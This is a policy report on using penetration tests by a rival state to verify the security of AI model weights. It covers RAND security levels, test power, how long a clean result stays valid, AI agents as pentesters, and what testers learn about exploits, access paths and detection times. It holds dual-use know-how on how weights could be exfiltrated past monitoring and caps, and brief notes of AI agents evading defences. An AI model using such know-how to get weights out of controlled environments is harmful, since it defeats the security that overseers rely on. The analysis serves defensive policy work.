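# Penetration testing by a rival state as a way to verify the security of AI model weights

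## Model weights, security levels and the problem of proof

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find out whether it can be done. Companies hire outside teams to run these tests, and governments run them on their own networks. One state could also run them on another. If two rival states agreed that each must protect its most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models from theft, each would want evidence that the other was keeping its promise, and the most direct way to get it is to try to steal a model. But a team that manages to reach a model has learned how to steal it. In this report, "host" means the state whose security is being tested, or the company that develops its models, and "rival" means the state that wants the assurance.

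### Model weights

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers arranged in a fixed structure called the architecture. Before training, the numbers are arbitrary. During training, developers run enormous amounts of text and other data through the architecture and adjust the numbers step by step to improve the output. The resulting numbers are the model weights, and the model's abilities depend on them. The weights of the largest models take up terabytes of storage. A thief can copy them like any other file and leave the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft.

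Training a model's weights costs far more than using them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. The architecture is a small secret that many engineers have to know, and an attacker may be able to work it out from the weights. The thief can then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and nobody can take the copy back. By 2024 RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

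The techniques and design know-how that make training more efficient are worth stealing, as well as the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found them scattered through code, documents, conversations and the memories of staff, so a developer cannot secure them all in one place. Because a developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, a state could promise to protect them and another state could hope to check that it had. The know-how would continue to leak under such an agreement.

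A state has reason to care whether its competitor's model weights are secure, because a third party may steal them. A model that helps its user build a weapon or attack a power grid is a danger to both states once a criminal group or another government has it. Theft also feeds a race, because a government that expects others to steal its competitor's best model next year has less reason to hold back its own programme now, even if the competitor has sincerely promised restraint.

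The third worry is that theft would undermine an agreed limit. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, considered how one state could monitor every running copy of another's model. One approach they found promising was to use strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and to watch that data centre closely. This fails if anyone steals the weights, because the stolen copy can run outside the inspectors' view.

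### Security levels and attackers

A rival can't check a promise of "good security", so an agreement would need a scale. Later work has taken up RAND's, which sorts attackers into five operational capacities (OC1 to OC5) by the people, time and money behind an operation, and defences into five security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each security level should stop attackers at the capacity with the same number. RAND's researchers built the scale from interviews with 32 experts and a list of 38 methods of attack, including guessed passwords, bribed employees, tampered equipment and armed break-ins. The table gives the definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint.

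| Level | Attacker (OC) | People and time | Budget for the operation | Defence (SL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | One person with limited professional skill, several days | Up to $1,000 | Likely stops amateur attempts |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Likely stops most such attempts |
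| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; insiders have less money and more access | Up to $1 million | Likely stops syndicates or insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | About 100 people from several professions, a year, with state resources | Up to $10 million | Likely stops most such operations |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | "Could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations |

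An OC5 operation has ten times as many people as an OC4 operation and a hundred times the budget. RAND estimated that each of the top cyber powers can mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but reserves OC5 operations for the handful of targets that matter most to it. The definition of SL5 is therefore cautious, and even a host that met it in full could only plausibly claim to be secure against such operations.

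RAND drew up a benchmark for each level, a list of measures that its experts regarded as roughly the minimum. Each list includes the measures from all lower levels. SL1 mostly requires sensible passwords, software updates and a reputable cloud provider. At SL3, employees work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 moves critical protections into hardware and includes a physical cap on how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights. SL5 requires eight independent layers of security and, except for the copies that serve users, complete isolation from outside networks.

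RAND's experts largely agreed about the lower end of this scale but disagreed deeply about the upper end. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against any attacker. Others thought no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation. If the second group is right, no one could meet a treaty requirement for SL5.

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Developers would first have to create several of the measures, some of which might take years, and would probably need help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025 that brings together engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators, has since drafted a standard. Version 0.1 is dated March 2026 and came out in May. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) aims to make SL5 possible for leading AI developers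 by 2028 or 2029, so that a developer could switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on whatever takes longest to arrange, such as secure buildings, suitable chips and staff vetting. Its central idea is a "weight enclave", a small zone inside an already isolated network. A physical limit on outgoing data would keep the weights from leaving the enclave even if the other defences failed.

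According to the draft, the AI chips on the market lack some of the protections it calls for, and the security model behind them leaves out physical attack. Reliable detection of malicious material in incoming data is still an unsolved research problem. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the state. The Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that houses the Task Force, writes on its undated project page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, that current best practice does not reach SL5 and that, on the default path, developers will probably not reach it before AI can automate AI research. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a more specialised design, a purpose-built SL5 facility for running models after training, but its connections are limited and its software is fixed. There are designs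 and a draft standard, but no public sign of a working SL5 developer. Until one exists, a full-strength attack by a top state would most likely succeed.

### Audits, inspections and penetration tests

A rival needs evidence about the defences themselves, because it cannot count on hearing about thefts. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The rival can get evidence about the defences in several ways, which differ considerably in what they show.

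In a document audit of the SL4 hardware cap on outgoing data, mentioned above, the auditor reads the design, the purchase records and the maintenance logs. These can establish that the host decided on the cap, paid for it and has a procedure for maintaining it, but not that the installed device matches the design. Checking that requires an inspection, in which visitors find the device, trace the cables in and out of the room, watch how the guards handle a delivery and compare all this with the paperwork. But they would miss a flaw in the device's software, and they would have no reason to visit another building where an engineer once left a spare copy of the weights.

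A penetration test can turn up either. The red team, meaning the people or AI agents who imitate a particular adversary, looks for an access path, a chain of steps that leads from outside the system to the weights. It doesn't have to defeat the cap if it can go around it. RAND gives the example of a spare copy, which lets a thief succeed even when the system's security is otherwise comprehensive. The same reasoning applies across all of RAND's categories of attack, since extra spending against hackers does nothing about a bribed employee. Even a complete, well-inspected list of measures therefore doesn't show that no path remains.

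A red team that gets in proves that an access path exists, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that none does, and its strength depends on the team's skill, time and access. Still, a penetration test is the only one of the three checks in which someone attempts what a thief would do.

Proposals for domestic regulation already treat penetration testing as separate from audits and inspections. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studies seven American security regimes, in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and sketches several for AI. The strictest, a set of mandatory standards under a new institute in the US Department of Commerce, would use audits, in-person inspections and independent government penetration testing. It also gets the paper's highest rating for the security it would achieve. But the developer's own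 government would do the testing, and it could prosecute a tester who misused what the test revealed, whereas a foreign intelligence service would be beyond its reach.

### Proposals and agreements between states

Published proposals for verifying AI agreements between states cover inspection in detail but barely cover penetration testing. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the agreements researchers have proposed rely largely on controlling the chips needed to build advanced AI, through measures that range from chip tracking to on-site inspection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes visits to data centres as deployable now and cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines visits to nuclear sites with cameras, sampling and satellite images. Visits take a lot of labour, however, and inspectors cannot be everywhere all the time. The same survey describes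 a four-grade scheme for auditing AI developers. Its top grade adds short-notice inspections, destructive testing of hardware samples and continuous monitoring for deception, but the scheme's designers do not consider that grade feasible yet.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes the most intrusive inspections of developers. Its 28 mechanisms for verifying a halt on certain AI research include full-time auditors whom an international authority would place within high-risk companies. They are modelled on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors, who have worked at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The paper also proposes international search warrants, perhaps issued by a judge whom the host country has accepted. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a less encouraging precedent for these. It lets any member demand a short-notice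 inspection of any facility in any member state, with no right of refusal, but no member has ever done so.

None of the 28 is a penetration test. Scher's auditors would look for forbidden research, not security flaws. He lists measures against the spread of models that can do AI research, but notes that they are not verification in the traditional sense. Scher and Thiergart also list protecting weights among the tasks that states must start early. In both schemes, each state is mainly responsible for securing weights within its own borders, and neither scheme has a rival state test that security by attacking it.

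Governments have not gone nearly as far as the researchers. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. The main difference between them is that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such tests examine what a model does and involve no attack on the company that stores it. A week later, public statements still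 did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen that month, Donald Trump spoke of a shared need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

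As of December 2026, no publicly known agreement in force requires a state to let a rival test the security of its AI developers. The incident channel comes closest, but a host could at best use it to report a theft that it had noticed and was willing to admit.

An agreement that did require such tests would have to settle who could carry them out. Commercial red teams can imitate a criminal gang, and the best of them can perhaps imitate an everyday operation by a foreign intelligence service. But an OC5 attack draws on infrastructure and access that only a few states have, and that they developed over decades. If the host is one of those states, its own agencies could mount a real attack on its developers, but the rival would have little reason to trust the host's report that they passed. The rival's agencies could run the same test and would believe their own result, but the host would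 have to invite an attack from the agencies that SL5 is meant to keep out.

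## How much a penetration test proves

How much a red team's failure to get in tells the rival depends mostly on how the two sides set up the test.

### From scope to retest

A test starts with its scope, the list of what the team may attack. For model weights, the scope should include every place that holds a copy and every person who can reach one, including suppliers. Owners usually want exceptions, often for good reasons. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found several exceptions when it reviewed the Pentagon's security tests of new weapons in 2018. In one case in GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, the system ran partly on its manufacturer's corporate networks, which the testers were not allowed to attack, although a thief would not be bound by that limit.

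The two sides then choose which attacker the team will imitate. Another system that GAO describes kept out remote users satisfactorily but failed against insiders and "near-siders", people who can get physically close to a system but have no account on it, such as visitors on a ship tour. The two states therefore have to specify which attacker a system is secure against, and RAND's operational capacities give them a common way to do so.

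The choice of attacker affects how much help the team should get. In a black-box test the team starts with what any outsider could learn. In a white-box test the host hands over the system's design and code, which can look unfair to the host. Some Pentagon programme managers complained to GAO that testers had received more information and access than an adversary would have. Officials at the National Security Agency (NSA) and the test organisations dismissed the complaint, saying that real adversaries aren't limited to two weeks or a small fixed budget, and that the extra access makes a short test more like an attack by a capable opponent.

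RAND also favours giving the team help. From SL3 upwards it calls for "advanced red-teaming" by an elite team from outside the company that can convincingly simulate the chosen attacker. Members would typically have worked in offensive security groups such as Google's Project Zero and have a record of finding and exploiting unknown flaws. The team gets enough money for complicated attacks. It also gets the design, the code and an employee's login details, so that it can play a dishonest member of staff. It generally gets anything else it requests that would let it test another part of the system. It pays special attention to the software through which employees use the weights, and to how that software checks who they are.

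RAND also requires the team to test each independent security layer separately, and the whole system fails if any layer does. It defines an independent layer as one that should hold even if all the others have collapsed. SL3 requires two such layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight. Without separate tests, a strong outer layer could hide a useless inner one, because a team that spent its whole budget on the outer layer would learn nothing about what lay behind it. An attacker with a zero-day for the outer layer would discover the weakness immediately. The rule is expensive, since a full test at SL5 consists of eight tests, each with a different starting point.

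At SL4 the testers also try to break into the building, and the outside team must have a proven record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services. Two further exercises assume a thief is already inside the protected zone. In one, a program repeatedly tries to copy itself and contact a server on the internet, which tests whether the zone is isolated. In the other, people start at the machine that stores the weights and look for any way to get data out.

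The team logs its actions and their times during the attack. Afterwards the two sides compare this log with the host's alarms to work out the detection time, which is how long the host took to notice the intruder. Detection time matters more for model weights than for most secrets because the files are so large. RAND suggests capping the data that can leave an SL4 storage site in a year at, for example, 5% of the size of the weights, so a full copy would take 20 years. A compressed or partial copy might be enough for a thief, and if it were a tenth of the size, copying it would take two years. Noticing the intruder after three weeks would limit the theft to a small part of even that copy.

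Pentagon operators did badly at noticing intrusions by testers. One test team worked for several weeks without being noticed. Another was deliberately noisy and still went unnoticed. In a third test, the alarm system correctly flagged the intrusion, but its warning light was always red and the operators had stopped looking at it. When testers forced one system to reboot, its operators suspected nothing because it often crashed.

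The last two steps, repair and retest, are easy to skip. One of the reports that GAO read found that the programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 flaws from an earlier assessment. The new team used the same flaws to take control. Officials said that they had identified a fix but that nobody had applied it because of a contractor's error. A host that does not fix the weaknesses a test finds is arguably worse off than before, because a list of them now exists.

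The most ambitious published plan for such tests is Sella Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which proposes that the US government hold quarterly "live-fire" exercises against strategically important AI systems. The NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would lead them, using zero-days, physical intrusion, manipulation of staff and insider credentials. Companies would have to fix critical flaws quickly. Nevo, the first author of RAND's study of model weights, wants intelligence agencies to run the exercises because commercial penetration testers cannot reproduce the advanced techniques that states use.

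Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, reach a similar conclusion, but their concern is that an enemy might secretly tamper with a model. They want intelligence agencies to attack developers' infrastructure while private specialists try to corrupt the models, beginning with one or two companies that volunteer. Their precedent is Eligible Receiver 97, a 1997 Pentagon exercise in which an NSA team exposed weaknesses across military networks and critical infrastructure using only publicly available tools and off-the-shelf equipment. In both proposals, a government tests its own country's companies, so a rival would have only that government's word for the result.

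### What remains after a clean result

Suppose the rival trusts the report of a clean result, meaning that the team found no access path. Two numbers determine the probability that one exists anyway. The first is *p*, the probability the rival assigned to an access path before the test. The second is *d*, the test power, which is the probability that the test finds an access path if there is one.

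If *p* is 0.5, then 50 out of 100 hosts have an access path. A test with a power of 0.8 finds the path at 40 of those 50 and misses it at 10. The 50 hosts without a path all get a clean result. That makes 60 clean results, 10 of them wrong, so a host with a clean result still has a one in six chance of having a path.

The general formula follows from the same steps. A clean result can come about in two ways. Either there is no path, with probability 1 − *p*, or there is a path and the test misses it, with probability *p*(1 − *d*). These add up to 1 − *pd*. The probability that a path remains is the second way's share of the total:

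*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

| Before the test (*p*) | Power 0.8 | Power 0.5 | Power 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 64% | 82% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 33% | 41% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 5% | 7% |

The middle row is the base case for the rest of the report. The inputs are illustrative, not estimates for a real developer. The table shows how quickly a clean result becomes less informative as the test gets weaker. At a power of 0.3, a clean result moves a rival only from 50% to 41%, which would hardly justify a change in policy.

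The starting probability matters just as much. No developer is publicly known to have reached SL5, so a rival that worries about top-priority state operations has reason to start near the top row. There, a path is still more likely than not to exist even after a strong test finds nothing. A clean result can make a rival more confident in a host that already has good defences, but it can't replace them.

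With more than one test, odds are easier to use than percentages, because each clean result multiplies the odds of a remaining path by 1 − *d*. Two tests with a power of 0.5 cut even odds to 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. This holds only if the second team is as likely to find a path the first team missed as the first team was. Teams with the same training, tools and forbidden areas tend to miss the same things, so a second clean result from such a team adds little evidence.

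The test's power is hard to measure. The host could plant a few flaws and count how many the team finds, but planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. In practice, the rival would have to judge *d* from the conditions of the test, such as how long it lasted and what was off-limits. The Pentagon's records show what those conditions are like when a rich and motivated organisation tests its own equipment.

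### What limits the power of a test

Between 2012 and 2017, the testers whose reports GAO reviewed found mission-critical weaknesses in nearly all the weapons under development that they tested. One two-person team got into a system in an hour and had full control of it in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, and a third downloaded 100 gigabytes of data. The testers used mostly simple tools, some of them free on the internet.

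These figures are old, and they come from weapons whose designers had mostly ignored computer security until about 2014, so they don't show how often an AI developer would fail. They are still relevant to the limits of testing, because GAO judged that even these teams, despite their many successes, had probably found only a small part of the weapons' vulnerabilities.

Time was one reason, since most assessments lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and outside events cut one to 41 hours. A determined adversary could spend months or years on the same target. The Pentagon's test office had noticed that longer tests generally find more weaknesses. With so little time, teams looked for the easiest way in and did not try to map the others. This is good practice for showing that a system is insecure, but after the host repairs the weakness the team used, it still does not know how many others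 there are.

The limits on scope did as much harm. The tests tended to leave out industrial control systems and devices without an internet connection, and none of those reviewed covered counterfeit parts. Testers often had to simulate a weapon's connections to other systems. Such gaps limit the power of a test. If 30% of the likely access paths to a set of weights run through bribed or blackmailed employees, and the agreement forbids testers to approach staff, the power cannot exceed 0.7. In the base case, a clean result then leaves at least a 23% chance that a path exists, even if the team would always find every other path.

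The same test office, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), published newer figures in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). It judged 6 of 12 systems able to survive attack in the year to September 2025, compared with 40 of 132 over the previous nine years. It rated two more as partly survivable and four as not survivable, mainly because of cyber weaknesses. These ratings also cover other kinds of attack, such as jamming and missiles, so they aren't a pass rate for penetration tests. Twelve systems are also too few to establish a trend.

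The office also graded the tests themselves, rating them fully adequate in only 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in 6 and inadequate in 4. The limitations it listed included networks and subsystems that were off-limits to cyber testing, much as in 2018. If a military cannot give its own testers full access to its equipment, full access will be even harder for a foreign team to get.

### Attackers stronger than the tester

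A penetration test can have high power against some attackers and low power against others, because they can use different access paths. Almost anyone can use a path that starts with a guessed password. Only a few governments can use one that needs three zero-days and an agent inside a chip supplier, and an ordinary red team would not find that path even with a year to look.

A good commercial team's test might have a power of 0.8 for the paths that a criminal syndicate could use and 0.3 for those open to a leading intelligence service. If the rival starts with even odds that each could get in, a clean result leaves a 17% chance that the syndicate could and a 41% chance that the intelligence service could. Even odds are probably too low for the intelligence service. A top state can do whatever a syndicate can, so its starting probability must be at least as high as the syndicate's and is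 probably much higher.

DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, has complained about this gap for years. *Cyber Assessments*, its summary for 2019, drew on nearly 40 assessments of commands and services and more than 60 test events, and described a "widening gap" between the abilities of the Pentagon's red teams and those of hostile states. In its account of 2022, DOT&E said persistent shortages of money and staff limited how well red teams could imitate such states. A year later it asked for more red-team resources to keep up with increasingly advanced threats, and reported that relatively simple cyberattacks by radio had caused critical disruptions. In another annual summary, DOT&E reported that red teams were having more trouble getting into networks and staying there, but estimated that the defenders were not improving faster than their likely adversaries. A host can therefore become harder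 for the same testers to break into every year without becoming any safer from the attackers who matter most.

The best argument for letting the rival's own agencies run the test is that they are among the attackers the defences are supposed to stop, so the test does not depend on another team imitating them. The rival could also judge the power of its own test better than anyone else. But the result would cover only the rival's agencies. A third state might have a source inside the host's company or an exploit that the rival lacks, so a clean result would be only weak evidence that the weights are safe from that state.

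### How long a result lasts

A penetration test shows how secure a system was on the days of the attack. Afterwards the host hires people, replaces machines, opens another data centre and updates its software. Good security practice makes the software change faster. At SL3, RAND recommends installing critical security updates within two days on personal devices and within seven on production systems. A host that meets these deadlines will soon be running software that the testers did not test. The updates fix known vulnerabilities but sometimes introduce new ones.

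A test result can also become outdated when nothing in the building changes, because attackers learn of more flaws. RAND's example is OpenSSL, software that protects a large share of the world's internet traffic. In the nine years after its maintainers began to grade flaws by severity, people reported 21 high-severity ones, about one every five months. Those flaws were already in the code when earlier testers examined it. Capable attackers often know of a flaw years before anyone reports it. After the report, many weaker attackers know of it too, and until the host installs the fix, they have a way in that they lacked on the day of the test.

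In the base case, a clean result from a test with a power of 0.8 leaves a 17% chance that a path remains. If each month of changes has a 3% chance of creating a new path, the chance that at least one exists rises to 24% after three months and 42% after a year. By then the rival knows about as much as it would have learned on the first day from a test with a power of 0.3. The 3% is again only an illustration, but any plausible rate makes a one-off test a poor basis for an agreement meant to last for years.

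The remedy is to test often and watch for changes between tests. Nevo's quarterly exercises follow this approach, and DOT&E recommends that the Pentagon keep collecting cyber data after a system enters service. Frequent testing is much more to ask of rival states, because each round gives the attackers another look at the system. An agreement could instead void a clean result after certain events, such as the addition of a storage site or a redesign of the software that handles the weights. The rival would then need some way to learn of such events.

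### AI agents as testers

Time and money limit what a penetration test can find, and AI lets testers do more with both. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) describes an unusually realistic trial in which ten professionals, six existing AI agents and a new system called ARTEMIS tested a live university network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS directs a team of AI agents and sorts the flaws they report. It found nine valid flaws and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Some of the best-known existing agents did worse than most of the professionals.

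Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, against $60 for a professional, so the same budget buys more than three times as many hours. The agents were also good at searching methodically and following several leads at once, which a team with 41 hours has to skip. At the time they struggled with programs that require clicking through windows and menus, and they raised more false alarms than people did. About 18% of the flaws ARTEMIS submitted were invalid. The formula assumes that a reported path is real, so somebody has to confirm each finding by following the path to its end. Between rivals, this would be sensitive because whoever confirms a path has to know it.

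Agents have improved since. In June 2026, Meserole told a US House committee in *The AI Security Landscape* (2026) that Anthropic's Mythos had become the first model to complete every task in Cybench, a widely used set of hacking exercises. A version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved a complex practice network built by Britain's AI Security Institute. Meserole, who heads an association of leading AI developers, argued that this progress had been gradual. An AI agent found and fixed a flaw in a common open-source database in 2024. Researchers at Berkeley used the leading models of spring 2025 to find 15 zero-days in open-source software, and Google's Big Sleep agent found about 20 that summer. Many public tests have become so easy for the best models that they no longer measure progress.

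The same month, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, reported on harder exercises that resemble company networks. The agents broke in through real flaws in web software and moved through the internal networks behind it. They altered their malicious code to get past the defences on individual machines, and they found weaknesses the designers had not planned. They completed a "non-trivial fraction" of the tasks but failed at others.

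This evidence all comes from networks with ordinary defences. A university network is very different from an isolated SL4 storage site, and no agent in these trials had to bribe a guard or tamper with a delivery. For the software part of an access path, though, agents should make each test more powerful, and they would make quarterly tests affordable.

AI agents help thieves as well. According to Meserole, groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have already used them at several stages of their operations, from scouting a target to copying out its data. When a developer openly releases a capable model, anyone can use it for attacks, and the developer can't enforce safeguards. The amateurs and criminals in RAND's lower levels can now do things that used to take a professional team, so last year's clean result now covers fewer of them. A repeat of the test should therefore use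 the newest agents available, even if the host has changed nothing.

### Can a test show that there is no path?

Security engineers often object that testing can show that flaws exist but never that they are absent. This is literally true, because the remaining probability in the formula reaches zero only if the power is exactly 1, and no real test has that power. A mathematical proof can rule out some kinds of flaw in a particular program, but the security of a set of weights also depends on buildings and people.

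A clean result is still evidence of security, even though it isn't proof. If the test has any power to find a weakness, a clean result lowers the probability that one exists. At a power of 0.8, that probability falls from 50% to 17%. States rarely get better evidence than that in other areas. They sign arms agreements knowing that inspectors may miss something, and they ask whether the chance of catching a violation is high enough. A rival that demanded proof that no weakness exists would have to reject all evidence about security, including a complete audit.

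A more practical version of the objection, which the formula does not answer, is that people tend to forget how weak a test was. Many of the Pentagon officials who spoke to GAO were sure that their systems were secure because of the controls they had installed, sometimes without any test. A clean result would make such confidence easier to defend, and a government seeking domestic support for an agreement would have good reason to leave out the test's conditions. At a power of 0.1, the remaining probability in the base case is 47%, but the press release would read the same as for a power of 0.8.

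A bare "no path found" is of little use between states unless the report also records who attacked, for how long, with what access and budget, and which targets and methods the agreement ruled out. If the host won't disclose those conditions, the rival should assume the test was unlikely to find a path even if one existed.

The host can provide most of what would make the test more likely to find a flaw. It can hand over the design, the code and a staff login, and let the rival's best people work uninterrupted for months. A team planning a real theft would ask for the same things.

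## What the attacking team learns

By the end of a test, the rival's red team may have working exploits, a map of access paths, a record of how long the host took to detect the team, and a good idea of how the guards and staff behave. If the test was white-box, the team has also read the host's design documents. The host can make some of this knowledge useless by fixing the flaws the team found, but those fixes won't change the layout of the building or the names of the people who work there, which a thief could use for years.

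### Exploits

An exploit is a working method of using a flaw to gain access. It stops working at the host once the host installs a fix, which the product's maker usually has to write. An exploit for a zero-day, a flaw the maker does not yet know about, therefore lasts until the maker finds the flaw or someone reports it.

Confiscating the testers' computers would not help much, because a tester who remembers where a flaw is can probably rebuild the exploit at home within a few weeks. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) studied more than 200 zero-days from 2002 to 2016, 40% of them still unknown to the public, and found that the median time to write a fully working exploit was 22 days once someone had found the flaw.

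In the same data, flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years after their first discovery. About a quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. In the 2017 Black Hat session *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, Lillian Ablon, the study's lead author, estimated a 5.7% chance per year that someone else would find the same flaw, but warned that the figure depends heavily on the length of the period examined.

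Suppose an unreported exploit that still works has the same chance of ceasing to work each month. If its average lifetime is *L*, the chance that it still works after time *t* is e^(−*t*/*L*). The top row of the table uses RAND's average, and the other rows use shorter averages as illustrations.

| Average lifetime | Still works after 6 months | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 years | 93% | 87% | 65% |
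| 2 years | 78% | 61% | 22% |
| 1 year | 61% | 37% | 5% |

RAND's data end in 2016, before AI agents could find zero-days. Google Threat Intelligence Group has more recent figures, but they cover only zero-days that attackers are known to have used. It counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Google reveals huge number of zero-days patched in 2025*. All the flaws in the 2025 count now have patches, so it leaves out every exploit that its owner is still using unnoticed or saving for later, which are the ones that last the longest.

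Attackers have also become quicker to use new flaws. In 2018 the first known attack came an average of 63 days after the release of a patch, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the yearly review of break-ins that Google's security firm Mandiant has investigated, estimates that by 2025 the first attack came on average about seven days before the patch. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) examined 884 flaws that attackers were first seen using in 2025 and found that attackers had used almost 29% of them on or before the day of the flaw's official listing. Some of those flaws were already public in other ways, so not all of them were zero-days. A host can't count on a patch arriving before the first attack, but these figures don't show how long a secret exploit lasts.

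AI has probably shortened that time, though it is unclear by how much. Defenders can now run agents over the same code that attackers study, and someone may already have been secretly holding some of the zero-days that agents at Berkeley and Google found in 2025. Several people may also find the same flaw at about the same time. *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) recounts that Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for three years until a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found it independently within a few days of each other. Such coincidences should become common if many people run similar agents on the same program. A rival that kept an exploit from a test could not then rely on the top row of the table.

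A fix protects only those who install it. Attackers were already using a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint Server when the patch came out in July 2025, and at least three more groups used it afterwards. This matters for model weights because AI developers use so much of the same software. RAND's 2024 study of model weights lists serious flaws in several common tools for running AI models, including Ray, which many leading AI companies use. If the rival's team found such a flaw at one developer and only that developer fixed it, the rival could still use it against the host's other developers and against third countries.

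Flaws could last longer in parts that the host builds for itself. At SL4, for example, all traffic in and out of the weight store passes through specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary code. Few outsiders ever examine such hardware, so a flaw in it could easily outlast RAND's average if the testers kept it secret. If they reported it, the host could fix every copy at once.

### Access paths

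The host can break an access path by repairing any one of its steps, but the team still knows the others. A path might run through a supplier's login, a flaw in a remote-access program, a neglected backup server and a network cable that bypasses the cap on outgoing data. If a thief starting from nothing has a 50% chance of finding each step, it has about a 6% chance of finding all four. If the host fixes only the remote-access program, a thief who has seen the test report needs one replacement step and has a 50% chance of finding it. These figures are illustrative. A state agency with its own stock of zero-days is well placed to supply a missing software step.

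The host can respond by repairing every step, including those that look harmless alone. Deleting a spare copy of the weights or closing a forgotten account takes an afternoon and removes the weakness completely. Other repairs are much harder, such as replacing a supplier that needs remote access to the cooling system or separating two buildings that share a network, and a host under commercial pressure may put them off. The Pentagon programme that had fixed only 1 of 20 known flaws shows that a list of weaknesses can stay useful to an attacker for a long time.

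A team that finds no path to the weights still learns which approaches failed, and a thief with that list can skip months of wasted work. A more thorough test produces a longer list. Because an SL5 test covers each of the eight security layers separately, the team would also study inner layers that a real intruder might never reach.

### Detection times

Dwell time is the period between a break-in and its discovery. In the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage it was 122 days. Some intruders who used the BRICKSTORM malware stayed for nearly 400 days, mostly because they hid in network equipment that cannot run ordinary security software. Victims were the first to notice the intrusion in 52% of all cases.

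These figures cover companies that called in Mandiant, so they exclude intruders whom nobody ever found. An AI developer with SL4 security should find intruders sooner. Still, the figures show how much the size of the weights helps a defender. Under the 5% yearly cap that RAND suggests for SL4, a thief stealing a copy compressed to a tenth of the full size could take about a sixth of that copy in 122 days and more than half in 400. At SL3, where no hardware cap covers every connection, 122 days might be enough to take the whole file.

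A thief who knows how long the host takes to detect an intruder knows how long it can safely stay and how much it can take. A test lets the rival measure this directly, but only up to the length of the test. If the team works unnoticed for three weeks, both sides learn only that detection takes longer than three weeks.

This measurement loses value slowly as the host makes repairs. The host can extend its monitoring to the devices the team hid in and keep its logs for longer than the 90 days that Kutscher describes as standard. But someone still has to read the alert, decide that it is serious and wake a manager who has the authority to cut off the network. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of victims who noticed the intrusion themselves rose from 43% to 52%, yet the median dwell time got longer. Retesting is the only good way for a host to find out whether its response has improved, but it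 also gives the rival an up-to-date figure.

### Guards and staff

In 2017 an employee of Heathrow Airport dropped an unencrypted USB stick in a London street. It held the times of security patrols, the positions of cameras and plans for protecting the Queen. RAND uses the incident to show the danger of stray copies, but a red team collects the same kind of information by watching. An airport can change its patrol times by the next morning, but moving the cameras takes longer, and the layout of the building stays the same.

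Testers who try to enter a data centre learn when shifts change, which deliveries the guards let in without checking and how the night staff treat someone who seems to belong there. Managers can then change the timetable and retrain the guards, but a staffing pattern that depends on how many guards they can afford is harder to change, and retrained people tend to return to old habits.

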